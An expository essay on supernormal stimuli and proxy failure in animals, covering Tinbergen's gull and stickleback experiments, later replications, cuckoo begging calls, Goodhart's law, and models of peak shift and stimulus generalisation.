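# Supernormal stimuli and evolutionary mismatch as exploitation of proxy rewards

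## Fitness, rewards and proxies

Some birds, offered a giant artificial egg alongside their own, prefer the giant one. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural cue that draws a stronger response than the natural object does. Much of the early work used gulls. According to *Baerends' eggs*, a University of Groningen museum page, the biologist Gerard Baerends painted about two hundred dummy eggs in the 1950s and 1960s, and made others that were glass, square or giant, to find out how a gull recognises its own. A gull that sits on a giant dummy warms an object that will never hatch, and its real eggs may go cold. This preference is puzzling because natural selection ought to have removed it.

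Some writers have suggested that junk food and pornography affect humans roughly as the giant egg affects the gull. These suggestions need separate evidence, but they describe the same pattern, in which an organism responds to a perceptible feature that used to accompany reproductive success, and a new object provides only that feature.

### Why organisms respond to cues

Fitness is an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations. Natural selection makes heritable traits that raise fitness more common, even if the organism neither represents fitness nor wants it.

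A gull could not easily track its fitness directly. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that any system with a complex goal faces three limits, all of which apply to a gull on a nest. The first is legibility. A gull cannot perceive how many grandchildren it has, or even whether the embryo inside an egg is alive. The second is prediction. Fitness depends on future events, so to calculate it the gull would have to forecast storms, foxes and next month's supply of fish. The third is the need to choose. An animal that ranks its options consistently (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C) behaves as if it had put them all on a single scale, and something has to serve as that scale.

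Organisms therefore use cues, perceptible features they use to judge what they cannot perceive directly, such as sweetness for energy. Cues can be narrow. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen's *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948) describes a hen that runs to the rescue when she hears a chick's distress call from behind a screen. She does nothing when she can see the chick struggling under a glass dome but cannot hear it. This hardly mattered for most of the history of hens, because a hen could normally hear a chick in trouble.

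The need for a common scale is the weakest of the three arguments for behaviour of this kind. Tinbergen thought that each innate reaction has its own mechanism and its own few cues, with no general appraisal of the object. When he offered herring gulls an egg of normal shape painted bright red, the birds repeatedly began to sit down, broke off to peck at it, and began again. The shape set off sitting and the colour set off pecking, which looks more like two competing responses than one estimate of the egg's worth. The common scale fits better where an animal learns what to value.

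### Two kinds of answer to "why"

There are two correct explanations for why the gull sits on the giant egg. An ultimate explanation describes how a trait spread through its effect on fitness in earlier generations. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism in the living animal: the cues it responds to, its nerves and hormones, and what it has learned.

Black-headed gulls illustrate the difference between ultimate and proximate explanations. After a chick hatches, the parents remove the empty shell from the nest. The ultimate explanation in *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L* is camouflage, since an empty shell makes the brood more conspicuous to predators. The proximate explanation concerns only which objects the gulls will carry off. They fairly often removed dummies that looked very little like eggshells. Experience also mattered, because gulls that had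 incubated black eggs responded better to black shell dummies than other gulls did.

The two answers are compatible, but treating them as one causes much confusion. The ultimate explanation does not imply that the gull is trying to hide its chicks. When a gull carries off some odd object, the mechanism is working normally, but the benefit that explains why the mechanism exists is missing.

Artificial objects are useful in research for this reason. *The value of artificial stimuli in behavioral research* lists uses of dummy eggs, including a proximate one, separating traits that occur together in real eggs, and an ultimate one, finding the evolved limits of an animal's flexibility. The giant egg partly serves both purposes.

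### Fixed responses and rewards that teach

What an animal inherits may be a response, or it may be a standard for judging results.

The hen's rescue run in response to the call is inherited, but experience can modify responses of this type. Tinbergen reviews experiments by the zoologist Seitz on a cichlid fish. Males that had grown up among their own kind courted only live females, and Seitz could not build a dummy that fooled them. A male that had grown up alone courted very simple models, including a silvery ball. Learning had made the inherited courtship response more selective, but it had no such effect on fighting, where both kinds of male attacked simple dummies. Tinbergen admitted that his evidence for a general contrast between innate and learned responses was scanty, but the fish show that an animal that is easily fooled at first can learn to be more selective.

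An evolved reward, by contrast, is an inherited disposition to find certain stimuli or outcomes reinforcing because they correlated with fitness in ancestral environments. The animal inherits what it finds rewarding but has to learn which behaviour obtains it. A child who finds sweetness reinforcing, for example, inherits no knowledge of biscuits but quickly learns where they are kept.

John and colleagues describe part of how the brain learns from rewards. Bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, accompany unexpected rewards and help the brain credit the stimuli and actions that led to them. Over many repetitions, the strengths of the relevant connections come to represent the average value of each action. The dopamine signal is therefore a proxy for value. It is also more closely tied to wanting than to liking, so something can be strongly reinforcing without being especially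 pleasant.

This makes a false reward more troublesome than a false trigger. A dummy that triggers a fixed response produces only that response, whereas something that produces reward without the usual benefit also trains the animal to seek it again, by whatever new route it can learn. Addictive drugs are the extreme case, because they act directly on dopamine signalling. The brain comes to overvalue everything connected with the drug, while other activities lose value by comparison.

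### Goodhart's law

Economists and administrators call a similar problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who raised it in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", though "tends to cease" would be more accurate. The measure is a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for a goal, and choice, reward or selection depends on it. Oliver Braganza, one of John's co-authors, gives the example of school tests in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). Test scores should measure knowledge, but once they matter enough, teachers and students may find ways to raise them without improving what students know.

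John and colleagues open with a case from Hanoi in 1902, when French officials who feared plague offered a reward for dead rats. The corpses piled up, so the officials switched to paying one cent per tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Soon rats without tails appeared in the city, perhaps because the catchers had let them go to breed, and some residents began to farm rats. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged.

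To compare cases as different as a colonial bounty and a peacock's tail, John and colleagues use four terms.

- The **regulator** is the part of a system that pursues a goal by giving some form of feedback.
- The **goal** is the state that the regulator seeks to establish.
- An **agent** is whatever the feedback acts on. It need not be conscious, or even active, but it must have more than one way of producing the proxy.
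- The **proxy** is the output or property of each agent that the regulator uses to approximate the goal.

"Agent" is the term most likely to mislead. When a person learns what to eat, the agents are the brain's representations of different foods, not the person. The regulator is a system in the brain that assigns value, and the agents compete for that value. When a food tastes sweet, its representation has more influence on later choices. The goal is nutrition, which the table simplifies to energy.

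| Case | Regulator | Goal | Agents | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi bounty | colonial government | fewer rats | residents | rat tails |
| Learning what to eat | the brain's valuation system | energy | representations of foods | sweetness |
| Choosing what to incubate | the gull | hatched chicks | eggs and egg-like objects | size |

The word "goal" also needs some care when applied to animals. The gull need not have any aim of leaving descendants. John and colleagues attribute goals to animals because it is an efficient way to describe their behaviour, without claiming anything about awareness.

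### When a proxy comes under pressure

John and colleagues use "proxy failure" to mean a divergence between proxy and goal, and they propose that pressure towards it arises when two conditions hold together.

A proxy can be exploited only if feedback based on it has consequences for the agents. Paying for rat tails, for example, brings in more tails, and rewarding sweetness strengthens the pull of sweet foods. Many writers on the subject add that higher stakes increase the pressure on the proxy.

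There must also be causal routes to the proxy that at least partly bypass the goal. Ripeness in a fruit raises both sweetness and energy, but the fat in a nut supplies energy with hardly any sweetness, and a calorie-free sweetener supplies sweetness with no energy. A regulator that rewards sweetness works well as long as ripe fruit is the main source of it. But because the feedback depends on sweetness alone, it reinforces eating the sweetener as readily as eating the fruit. In Hanoi, the bypass was farming rats, which was easier than hunting them in the sewers. John and colleagues think that bypasses are often easier, and that more complex systems probably contain more of them, though they concede that nobody has yet rigorously tested the idea about complexity.

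Pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail. Some proxies have such a tight causal link to the goal that there is little room to satisfy the proxy without reaching the goal. Selection also tends to correct large errors when it acts on the regulator itself. For example, a gull that regularly lost chicks because of its taste in eggs would leave fewer descendants with the same taste. This correction takes generations and requires the harmful situation to keep occurring, so it does not happen when one biologist carries a dummy egg into one colony.

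### An egg of 20 centimetres

Some invented numbers show why selection might leave the gull's preference in place. Suppose that a species lays eggs between 4 and 6 cm long, and that the chance of hatching rises in a straight line from 60 per cent at 4 cm to 80 per cent at 6 cm. For an egg of length *s*, in centimetres, the chance is

*h(s)* = 0.6 + 0.1 × (*s* − 4), for *s* between 4 and 6.

Within that range, a gull that always favours the larger of two eggs always favours the one more likely to hatch. At *s* = 20, however, the formula gives a hatching chance of 2.2, or 220 per cent, which is impossible. The straight line must therefore end before that size, but we can't tell from eggs of 4 to 6 cm where it ends or what happens beyond that point. The chance of hatching might level off or decline, and for a wooden egg it is zero.

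Two hypothetical gulls inherit different rules for choosing between eggs. Gull A prefers the larger egg. Gull B prefers the larger egg up to 7 cm and ignores anything bigger. When all the eggs in a nest measure between 4 and 6 cm, A and B make identical choices and raise the same number of chicks, so selection has no difference to act on. If B's upper limit requires any extra machinery, A has a slight advantage. If a biologist then puts down a 20 cm dummy egg, A deserts three 5 cm eggs, each with a 70 per cent chance of hatching, and loses 2.1 expected chicks, while B ignores the dummy and loses none. A's preference for giant eggs never helped its ancestors. It is a by-product of a rule they had used only on eggs of 4 to 6 cm.

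Real gulls may be closer to A than to B, because Tinbergen reports that they will incubate rounded objects within a very wide range of sizes. However, accepting a large object doesn't show a preference for it, which needs a separate test.

The example also shows a limit of the two conditions. Incubating a wooden egg doesn't produce more wooden eggs, so no feedback has pushed them towards giant size. The proxy fails because the egg is outside the range in which the proxy worked. Cuckoos, by contrast, leave their eggs for other birds to raise. Eggs that hosts accept produce more cuckoos, so selection on the cuckoo favours whatever features lead hosts to accept an egg. The proxy therefore fails in different ways in the two cases, even if the nesting bird makes the same mistake.

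### Fitness and welfare

Whether a proxy has failed depends on the goal it is judged against. For a gull, biologists normally take that goal to be fitness. For people there are at least two other candidates, the person's welfare and the person's own goals, and the same behaviour can serve one while working against another.

Artificial sweeteners are the clearest example of what John and colleagues call proxy appropriation, in which a conscious person exploits the failure of a lower-level proxy for their own purposes. A diet drink fails to meet the goal for which sweet taste evolved because it provides the taste without the energy, but people buy it because it lacks the energy. Contraception similarly lowers fitness, and the people who use it mostly regard that as its purpose. The gull sitting on a wooden egg also loses fitness, though it may be perfectly comfortable. Conversely, a diet that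 leads to heart disease at seventy may reduce fitness very little but welfare a great deal.

Something can therefore lower a person's fitness without making them worse off, or exploit an evolved reward without wronging them. John and colleagues say that reducing human goals to biological fitness is neither accurate nor desirable.

Researchers disagree about whether people can fail by their own standards. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that an addict's drug-taking reflects the addict's preferences by definition. On that view, a person's reward system cannot lead them away from what they want, because what they want is whatever they choose. John and colleagues object that this rules out the problem by assumption. Their account applies whether the goal is fitness, welfare or something else, and requires only that what people choose can differ from what would serve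 their goals.

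## What a supernormal stimulus is, and what Tinbergen's experiments showed

A male three-spined stickleback defending a territory will attack a crude wooden float if its underside is red. The red is a sign stimulus, Tinbergen's term for the small part of a situation that sets off an innate response. The fish rarely attacks the wrong thing, because a red object that enters its territory is nearly always another male in breeding colours.

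A releaser is a feature that evolved because it supplies a sign stimulus to another animal, usually one of the same species. The stickleback's red belly is a releaser, and the red spot on a herring gull's bill, which chicks peck at for food, is usually considered one too. The size of an egg can be a sign stimulus without being a releaser, because it is not thought to have evolved to make gulls sit on the egg.

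Altering a natural stimulus normally weakens the response to it. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) describes a supernormal response as one in which the altered stimulus works better than the original. Tinbergen thought each innate response had a separate mechanism behind it, which he called the "innate releasing mechanism". Biologists now make little use of that idea, but a supernormal stimulus can be defined without it, simply by comparing the strength of two responses.

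The definition also leaves out harm. A chick that pecks at a painted knitting needle for half a minute loses almost nothing, yet the needle is supernormal if the chick pecks at it more than at its parent's bill. Whether the response lowers fitness is a further matter, and it needs its own evidence. Four questions keep these points apart:

- Which natural cue does the organism track?
- Does the object exaggerate that cue?
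- Does the organism prefer the exaggerated version in a direct comparison with the natural one?
- Does responding carry a cost?

An object can qualify as supernormal whatever the answer about cost. It can't qualify merely because an animal accepts it.

An experimenter can compare two objects directly by putting both in front of the animal at once, or by presenting them one after the other and counting the responses to each. Presenting them in turn is often easier with a day-old chick, but chicks lose interest in things they have seen repeatedly, so the order and number of presentations can change the result. This problem affected one of Tinbergen's most famous experiments.

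### The red rod

A herring gull chick begs by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot on the lower half, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. In a study published in 1950, Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and counted the pecks. The model that drew the most pecks hardly resembled a head; it was a thin red rod, sharpened at one end, with three white bands near the point.

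Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistical test on this result. Ross-Smith tested it statistically almost sixty years later in a closely related species, the lesser black-backed gull, on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. She hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so they had no experience of adult gulls, and tested most of them at about a day old. Each chick saw a red rod, a flat card model of a gull's head in profile, and a card model of the head from below, in random order. In 30 seconds the chicks gave the rod 21.7 pecks on average, the profile 17.1 and the view from below 16.2. They pecked the rod about 27 per cent more often than the profile, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

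A flat card head is a poor substitute for a real parent, though. In another of Ross-Smith's tests, among chicks that had spent time in the nest, the heavier (and so probably older) ones pecked less at flat models and more at solid models and real heads. Chicks' preference for the rod over a card head may therefore not predict whether they would prefer it to a real gull, at least once they know their parents.

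Ross-Smith then tested which features of the rod mattered. With 22 chicks she added one feature of the rod at a time to the ordinary card head. With another 22 she used heads that had all the rod's features except one.

| Feature | Pecks in 30 seconds when it was the only one added | Pecks in 30 seconds when it was the only one missing |
|---|---|---|
| White bands | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 |
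| Extra length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| *For comparison: ordinary card head* | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| *For comparison: red rod* | 20.9 | 22.0 |

The white bands had the largest effect and the red colour probably the second largest, while length and thinness had little effect. Ross-Smith added up the gains from the four single features and got 10.95 pecks, very close to the rod's whole lead of 10.5 over the ordinary head. In a side-by-side test, ten chicks gave 16.3 pecks to a red strip with three white bands 3 mm wide and 1.4 to a plain red strip.

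This makes the rod a less clear example than its fame suggests. The red plausibly exaggerates the spot on the parent's bill, but none of the large white-headed gulls has white bands there. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the bands worked by adding contrast, in which case they exaggerate the contrast between the spot and the bill. Ross-Smith suspects instead that they resemble the segments of worms. It is therefore unclear which natural cue the bands, the most powerful part of the stimulus, exaggerate.

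The size of the effect also varies between experiments. In the series where Ross-Smith added single features, the rod drew twice as many pecks as the ordinary head. In the second series, where she removed single features, the ordinary head drew so many pecks that its score did not differ significantly from the rod's. The head, the rod and the age of the chicks were much the same both times. She suggests that the chicks pecked more overall in the second series because nearly every model in it was highly attractive. If so, the rod's advantage depends partly on what else a chick has just seen and can't be expressed as a single percentage.

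The preference also has a limit. Ross-Smith offered 54 chicks rods of different thicknesses, and pecking rose from 13.3 pecks in 30 seconds at 1 mm to 18.6 at 4.5 mm, then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm.

Results from other gull species at first seem to conflict. The zoologist Jack Hailman worked with laughing gulls in North Carolina in 1959. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962), he reports that nine chicks pecked 26.8 times a minute at a model with an ordinary bill and 20.7 times at one with a very long, thin bill. The difference could be due to chance, but it is not evidence of a supernormal effect. Hailman concluded that herring gull chicks preferred the long, thin bill to a normal one, but laughing gull and black-headed gull chicks did not. However, Ross-Smith cites reports of supernormal pecking in laughing, black-headed and ring-billed gulls.

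Part of the conflict may come from treating a long, thin bill and a banded red rod as the same stimulus. Hailman changed only the shape of the bill, and shape alone had almost no effect in Ross-Smith's gulls either. Hailman's laughing gulls might have ignored the shape and still pecked hard at the rod.

### The red spot

Many textbooks describe a different experiment. Tinbergen showed chicks model heads with different patches to test whether the presence, colour and position of the patch on the bill affected pecking. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment*, the results showed that the red dot was "necessary" for pecking.

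The Dutch biologist Carel ten Cate went back to the 1948 article in which Tinbergen first published his figures, and found that the chicks had pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) explain in *Tinbergen revisited* that Tinbergen later blamed this result on a flaw in his method. He had presented the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted his data to allow for this. In later accounts he described an experiment in which the chicks saw every model equally often, but he never carried it out.

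Tinbergen simplified the story as he retold it. *Gulled?*, a blog post on ten Cate's historical essay, describes how he extrapolated from several experiments and abridged the account for his books, and how textbook writers then shortened it further. A journalist at *Nature*, quoted in *Taking science on faith* (2009), compared the study to an anecdote that became "slightly more legendary each time its author retold the story".

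In an abstract that Machteld (2013) reproduces on a blog, ten Cate considers two possible explanations for Tinbergen's change to the result: the historical setting and "expectancy biases", the tendency of researchers to find what they expect. In the late 1940s the dominant view of animal behaviour stressed learning, while Tinbergen was arguing that animals are born with instincts suited to their surroundings. A clear preference for red in newly hatched chicks would have helped his case. This gave him a motive to tidy the result, but it doesn't show that his correction was wrong.

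Ten Cate's group therefore tested the correction, using replicas of the original models. They first followed Tinbergen's actual procedure and showed the red-patched model more often than the others. Red again did not rank first. They then showed all the models equally often, as Tinbergen had described but not done, and this time the chicks preferred red. The ranking of the other models did not change. The chicks' interest in the red model had also declined disproportionately when they saw it more often, as it should have if Tinbergen's explanation is right.

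Tinbergen was right that herring gull chicks prefer a red patch, and probably right about why his data hadn't shown it. Ten Cate and colleagues call the match between his corrected data and their results reasonable. However, the corrected figures are still not observations, and the replication doesn't support the claim that red is necessary. In 1948, a black patch drew many pecks, more than the red one did.

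The replication also has no bearing on the red rod. Chicks normally see a red spot on a yellow bill, so a preference for red over black identifies a sign stimulus but doesn't show that it is supernormal. Even if Ten Cate's group had found that chicks prefer black, Ross-Smith's chicks would still have pecked harder at the rod than at a card head. Macmillan conflates the two effects by reporting that a pencil with a red eraser drew a stronger response than an accurate model head without a red dot. Real herring gulls have the dot, so to show that the pencil is supernormal, someone would have to compare it with a head that has one.

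### Eggs, butterflies and sticklebacks

Egg tests fit the four questions better than the rod does. In 1951 Tinbergen described supernormal responses to eggs in oystercatchers, herring gulls and greylag geese. An oystercatcher offered an oversized dummy egg will choose it over its own. Baerends and R. Drent greatly extended the herring gull work in a 1982 monograph, and other researchers later added pied flycatchers to the list. Ross-Smith notes in a review of these cases that the birds respond to particular colours as well as sizes.

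An oversized dummy egg clearly exaggerates a cue that is easy to identify, its size. The experimenter can also offer the bird the dummy and a normal egg at the same time, which avoids the problem with repeated presentations that misled Tinbergen. A bird that prefers the dummy could lose its own clutch. But if the biologist removes the dummy after the test, the experiment has measured only a preference, and the loss of chicks is an inference about what would happen if the bird kept sitting on the dummy.

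For the silver-washed fritillary, a large orange butterfly, the exaggerated cue is partly movement. A flying female's wings make a flashing pattern that attracts males. The German zoologist Dietrich Magnus reported in 1958 that males responded more strongly when he raised the frequency of the flashes. Male fritillaries have also chosen plain orange paper models over receptive females with their usual markings. This test was harder than most because the natural alternative was a living mate rather than another dummy. A male that courts paper loses at least some time, but a preference test can't measure how many matings he misses.

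An animal can prefer a supernormal stimulus without ignoring a smaller one. Female sticklebacks from a marine population were shown two dummy males of different sizes at the same time, both moving on a carousel that roughly imitated the circling of a courting male. The females followed the larger dummy more, even though it was 25 per cent longer than the largest males in their population. They divided their courtship between the dummies in proportion to size, and visible area was the best predictor of the split. A dummy with one and a half times the visible area of the other would therefore get about 60 per cent of the attention. The pattern was the same in females that followed the dummies a lot and those that followed them little.

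"Preferred" can therefore mean different things. The hypothetical gull A deserts three good eggs for a wooden one, whereas a female stickleback only shifts some of her effort towards the bigger male. Both responses are supernormal, but the likely harm differs greatly.

Ross-Smith's review reports that female widowbirds favour males whose tails an experimenter has lengthened, which fits the definition of a supernormal stimulus. It also reports that female least auklets prefer males with crests, although males of their species naturally have none. The crest doesn't exaggerate an existing feature, so if it counts as supernormal, the term must cover some entirely new features as well as enlarged versions of old ones. That makes it harder to predict what an animal will strongly prefer.

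### Cuckoo calls

Brood parasites provide a test outside the laboratory. A common cuckoo chick gets rid of the other eggs and chicks in the nest, but it is large enough to need about as much food as a whole brood of its hosts' young. Its begging calls seem to help it get that much. According to earlier work reviewed in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025), a single cuckoo in a reed warbler's nest stimulates its foster parents as strongly as an entire brood of warblers would. The cuckoo's calls far exceed those of one warbler chick but only equal those of a full brood, so whether they are supernormal depends on the comparison.

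The same review describes effects on several other birds. Red-winged blackbirds brought more food in response to cuckoo calls than to those of brown-headed cowbirds, another brood parasite. Shiny cowbird calls increased feeding by house wrens, which are hosts, and by great tits, which are not. These results suggested that some parasites use a signal that works on almost any parent bird.

The cuckoo harms its hosts severely, since the parents lose their own brood and then raise an unrelated chick. Most of the harm comes from the cuckoo chick removing its nestmates, which would be just as damaging if its calls had no effect. The calls add the extra work of feeding the chick.

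Tian and colleagues expected to find the same increase in barn swallows. They worked at a reserve in north-eastern China where cuckoos had laid in 62 of 373 nests of the oriental reed warbler, the cuckoos' main local host. An earlier survey there had found no cuckoos in 349 swallow nests, though one case a year was found in a nearby village from 2021 to 2024. The researchers fixed a speaker within 30 cm of each nest and filmed the parents for an hour at a time. They played no sound for one hour, and in the others they played the calls of swallow chicks, of cuckoos raised by reed warblers or, in 2023 only, of a cuckoo raised by swallows. The experiment used 17 nests in 2019, 28 in 2021 and up to 48 in 2023.

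Male swallows brought food less often during both kinds of cuckoo call than during silence or swallow calls. Females did so only during the calls of cuckoos raised by reed warblers.

Several features of the experiment make the decrease hard to interpret. The cuckoo calls were quieter than the swallow calls, at about 62 and 59 decibels compared with 66, so they may have conveyed less hunger. The researchers recorded all the swallow-raised cuckoo calls on a mobile phone, from one chick that was older than the others. They also ran the silent hour first at every nest, which makes it hard to separate an effect of the calls from an effect of time or disturbance. Finally, even swallow calls, which come from the females' own species, made no significant difference to their feeding compared with silence, so playing calls from a speaker beside the nest may be a weak way to test what affects it.

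None of this supports the prediction that feeding would increase. The calls of the warbler-raised cuckoos, which came from ten nests, did not lead either sex to feed more. Tian and colleagues conclude that these calls suit the cuckoo's usual hosts and that evolving a universal signal would put cuckoos at a disadvantage. Their data support the first claim better than the second, because they didn't measure any such disadvantage.

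Supernormal stimuli are thus well established. Birds, fish and insects have all responded more strongly to an exaggerated size, colour or movement than to the natural version. But the same exaggeration can work on one species and fail on another, and even a reliable preference may do the animal very little harm.

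## Why an exaggerated cue can beat the real thing

Selection could not remove the hypothetical gull A's preference for 20 cm eggs, because its ancestors never encountered eggs that large. But this lack of selection could equally have allowed gulls to ignore giant eggs or flee from them, so it doesn't explain why animals so often respond more strongly to the exaggerated object.

### Which responses keep rising

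A generalisation gradient is a curve showing how strongly an animal responds to each stimulus in a range, including ones it has never encountered. In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed such curves in insects, fish, birds, mammals and other groups, and identified two main shapes.

Some changes alter a stimulus's intensity, as when a light gets brighter or a sound gets louder. The response often keeps rising past the familiar intensity, and some new stimuli draw much stronger responses than any familiar one. Other changes, such as a change of colour, redistribute a roughly constant amount of stimulation among the receptors. The response then peaks close to the familiar stimulus, at a level not much higher than the response to that stimulus. Both patterns appear in learned and inherited behaviour.

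Ghirlanda and Enquist give examples of each in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*. Pigeons that had earned food during a 1000 Hz tone, but not in silence, responded most at or near 1000 Hz and treated distant tones much like silence. Herring gulls with two grey dummy eggs on the nest rim consistently chose the lighter one, although they did not reliably prefer pure white. The darker a dummy female was, the more often male grayling butterflies chased it.

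Endler and Basolo (1998) list size alongside volume and brightness as features for which preferences can be open-ended. A giant egg covers more of a gull's retina than a normal one, so size may well work like an intensity. If so, a strong preference for a giant egg is less surprising than an equally strong preference for an egg of a slightly unusual colour.

### The costs of two mistakes

A bird that finds an egg-like object by its nest can make two mistakes. It can reject a real egg, or it can accept something that isn't one. Let *R* be the number of expected chicks it loses by rejecting a real egg, *A* the number it loses by accepting a false one, and *p* the probability that the object is real. Accepting is the better bet when *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, which means when

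*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

Suppose a real egg has a 70 per cent chance of hatching, so *R* is 0.7, and sitting on a pebble wastes a little warmth, which reduces the expected number of chicks by 0.05. The bird should then accept anything with more than about a 7 per cent chance of being a real egg. If the false egg is a cuckoo's and the bird loses 2.1 chicks by accepting it, the threshold rises to 75 per cent.

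Birds may tolerate very odd objects because rejecting a real egg does more harm than accepting a wrong object. But this doesn't explain why a bird would prefer a giant dummy to its own egg, since it would accept both. For the bird to prefer the dummy, most of the things it might confuse with eggs have to be smaller than real eggs.

Suppose that eggs average 5 cm in length and pebbles average 4 cm, that both vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, and that they are equally common. The odds that an object of length *s* is an egg are then *e* raised to the power 4(*s* − 4.5), or about 7 to 1 at 5 cm and about 400 to 1 at 6 cm. A bird that ranked objects by these odds would correctly choose an unusually large egg over an average one. The odds rise without limit only because this example has no large objects other than eggs.

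### Cues that add up

Ross-Smith's red rod suggests that animals may also respond by adding up separate cues, since its separate features together accounted for almost all of its lead over a card head. If an animal adds cues in this way, a strong cue can make up for a missing one, so a rod can outdo something shaped like a gull. An experimenter can also exaggerate every cue at once, whereas a real gull's bill can't be exaggerated as freely because the gull has to use it.

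Addition has limits, however. In a 1957 experiment discussed by Ghirlanda and Enquist, Kalish and Guttman rewarded pigeons for pecking at two colours. The birds' responses showed two separate peaks when the wavelengths were 30 nanometres apart. At 10 nanometres apart, the peaks merged into one, but the birds pecked only slightly more at the colours in between. If the two learned responses had simply added, the birds should have pecked far more at those colours. Adding different features of one object seems to work better than adding neighbouring values of the same feature.

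### Peak shift

Animals can also acquire a preference for an exaggerated stimulus in a few training sessions. In 1959 the psychologist Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit at 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, but not for pecking at a longer wavelength. He then tested them with a range of colours. Pigeons that had learned to ignore 555 nanometres pecked most at around 540, which had never been rewarded. Across groups, the peak shifted further from the unrewarded colour when that colour was closer to 550. Pigeons trained with 550 alone showed no shift.

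The traditional explanation comes from Kenneth Spence, who proposed in 1937 that rewarded training builds up a bell-shaped curve of excitation around one stimulus, while unrewarded training builds up a curve of inhibition around the other. The response is the difference between them. Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 with an excitatory curve of height 1, and the unrewarded stimulus at −1 with an inhibitory curve half as high. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the net response at *x* is

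*N(x)* = *e*^(−*x*²/2) − ½ *e*^(−(*x*+1)²/2).

This gives a response of 0.11 at the unrewarded stimulus and 0.70 at the rewarded one. The highest response, 0.74, comes at about *x* = 0.29. The excitatory curve is flat at its top, so a small step to the right loses almost no excitation, while the inhibitory curve is still falling steeply there. By *x* = 1 the loss of excitation outweighs the drop in inhibition, and the response is down to 0.54.

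The gain at the peak is only about 6 per cent, and the preferred value lies close to the rewarded one. This fits the modest shifts animals show with colours, but it doesn't explain well why a bird would prefer an egg far larger than any it has seen.

The same arithmetic predicts a mirror-image effect, with the lowest response at about −1.9, beyond the unrewarded stimulus. This is hard to see in an ordinary experiment because animals hardly respond to anything in that region. In 1965 Guttman avoided this problem by first rewarding pigeons for pecking at 19 colours between 510 and 600 nanometres. After he had trained them to tell 550 from 560, their lowest response was to a colour beyond the unrewarded one.

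Moving the unrewarded stimulus changes the size of the shift.

| Distance between the two stimuli | Position of the highest net response |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 |

Hanson's results with pigeons match the upper part of the table, where the shift grows as the stimuli get closer. When the stimuli are very close, the shift shrinks again, because the two curves almost coincide and subtracting one from the other leaves a smaller copy of the original curve. Baddeley, Osorio and Jones (2007) found something like this in poultry chicks, whose preferences shifted less after they had learned a fine colour discrimination than after a coarse one, a result they describe as contrary to some predictions. But if the inhibitory curve is as high as the excitatory one, the shift keeps growing however close the stimuli get, so a theory that doesn't specify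 the height of the inhibitory curve can accommodate either result.

Spence's subtraction has two clearer faults. First, it can only lower responses. The best net response, 0.74, is below the 1 that the rewarded stimulus would draw without inhibition, yet animals may respond more strongly after discrimination training than they did to the rewarded stimulus before it. *Peak Shift, Prototypicality and Aesthetic Experience*, a commentary on a theory of art, treats this as a separate effect called behavioural contrast. Second, bell curves return to zero on both sides, so subtracting one from another can't produce a response that keeps rising with brightness or loudness.

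### Overlap in the sense organs

Ghirlanda and Enquist describe a stimulus by how active it makes each receptor, on a scale from 0 to 1, without assuming any bell curves. To find the overlap between two stimuli, they multiply the two activities for each receptor and add up the results. The model predicts a stronger response the more a new stimulus overlaps with the rewarded stimulus and the less it overlaps with the unrewarded one.

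An object can overlap with an egg more than the egg overlaps with itself, by making the same receptors more active, although nothing can be more similar to the egg than the egg itself.

They apply the model to ringed plovers, which nest on greyish-brown ground and lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles. In 1937 Koehler and Zagarus found that the birds preferred dummy eggs with black speckles on a white background. Two receptors are enough to show how the model accounts for this preference, one responding to the egg's background colour and the other to a speckle. The table uses invented receptor activities, with the natural egg as the rewarded stimulus and the bare nest as the unrewarded one.

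| Object | Activities | Overlap with egg | Overlap with nest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black speckles on white | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Natural egg | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Plain, nest-coloured egg | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Light speckles on dark | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.50 | −0.08 |

Ghirlanda and Enquist propose that the birds prefer the black-and-white dummy because it exaggerates what distinguishes an egg from the ground. They call this interpretation provisional because Koehler and Zagarus tried no other dummies, and they suggest testing plainer and reversed eggs.

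The model also implies that an exaggerated cue need not be bigger or brighter. In a 1975 experiment, some rats earned rewards when a noise was at 87 decibels but not at 78, and others the reverse. Both groups responded more as the noise moved from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one, and more still as it moved beyond. For the rats rewarded at 78 decibels, the exaggerated cue was therefore a quieter noise. Similarly, zebra finches learn early in life from their parents' appearance how to tell the sexes apart, and males prefer a beak colour that differs from their mother's in the direction away from their father's.

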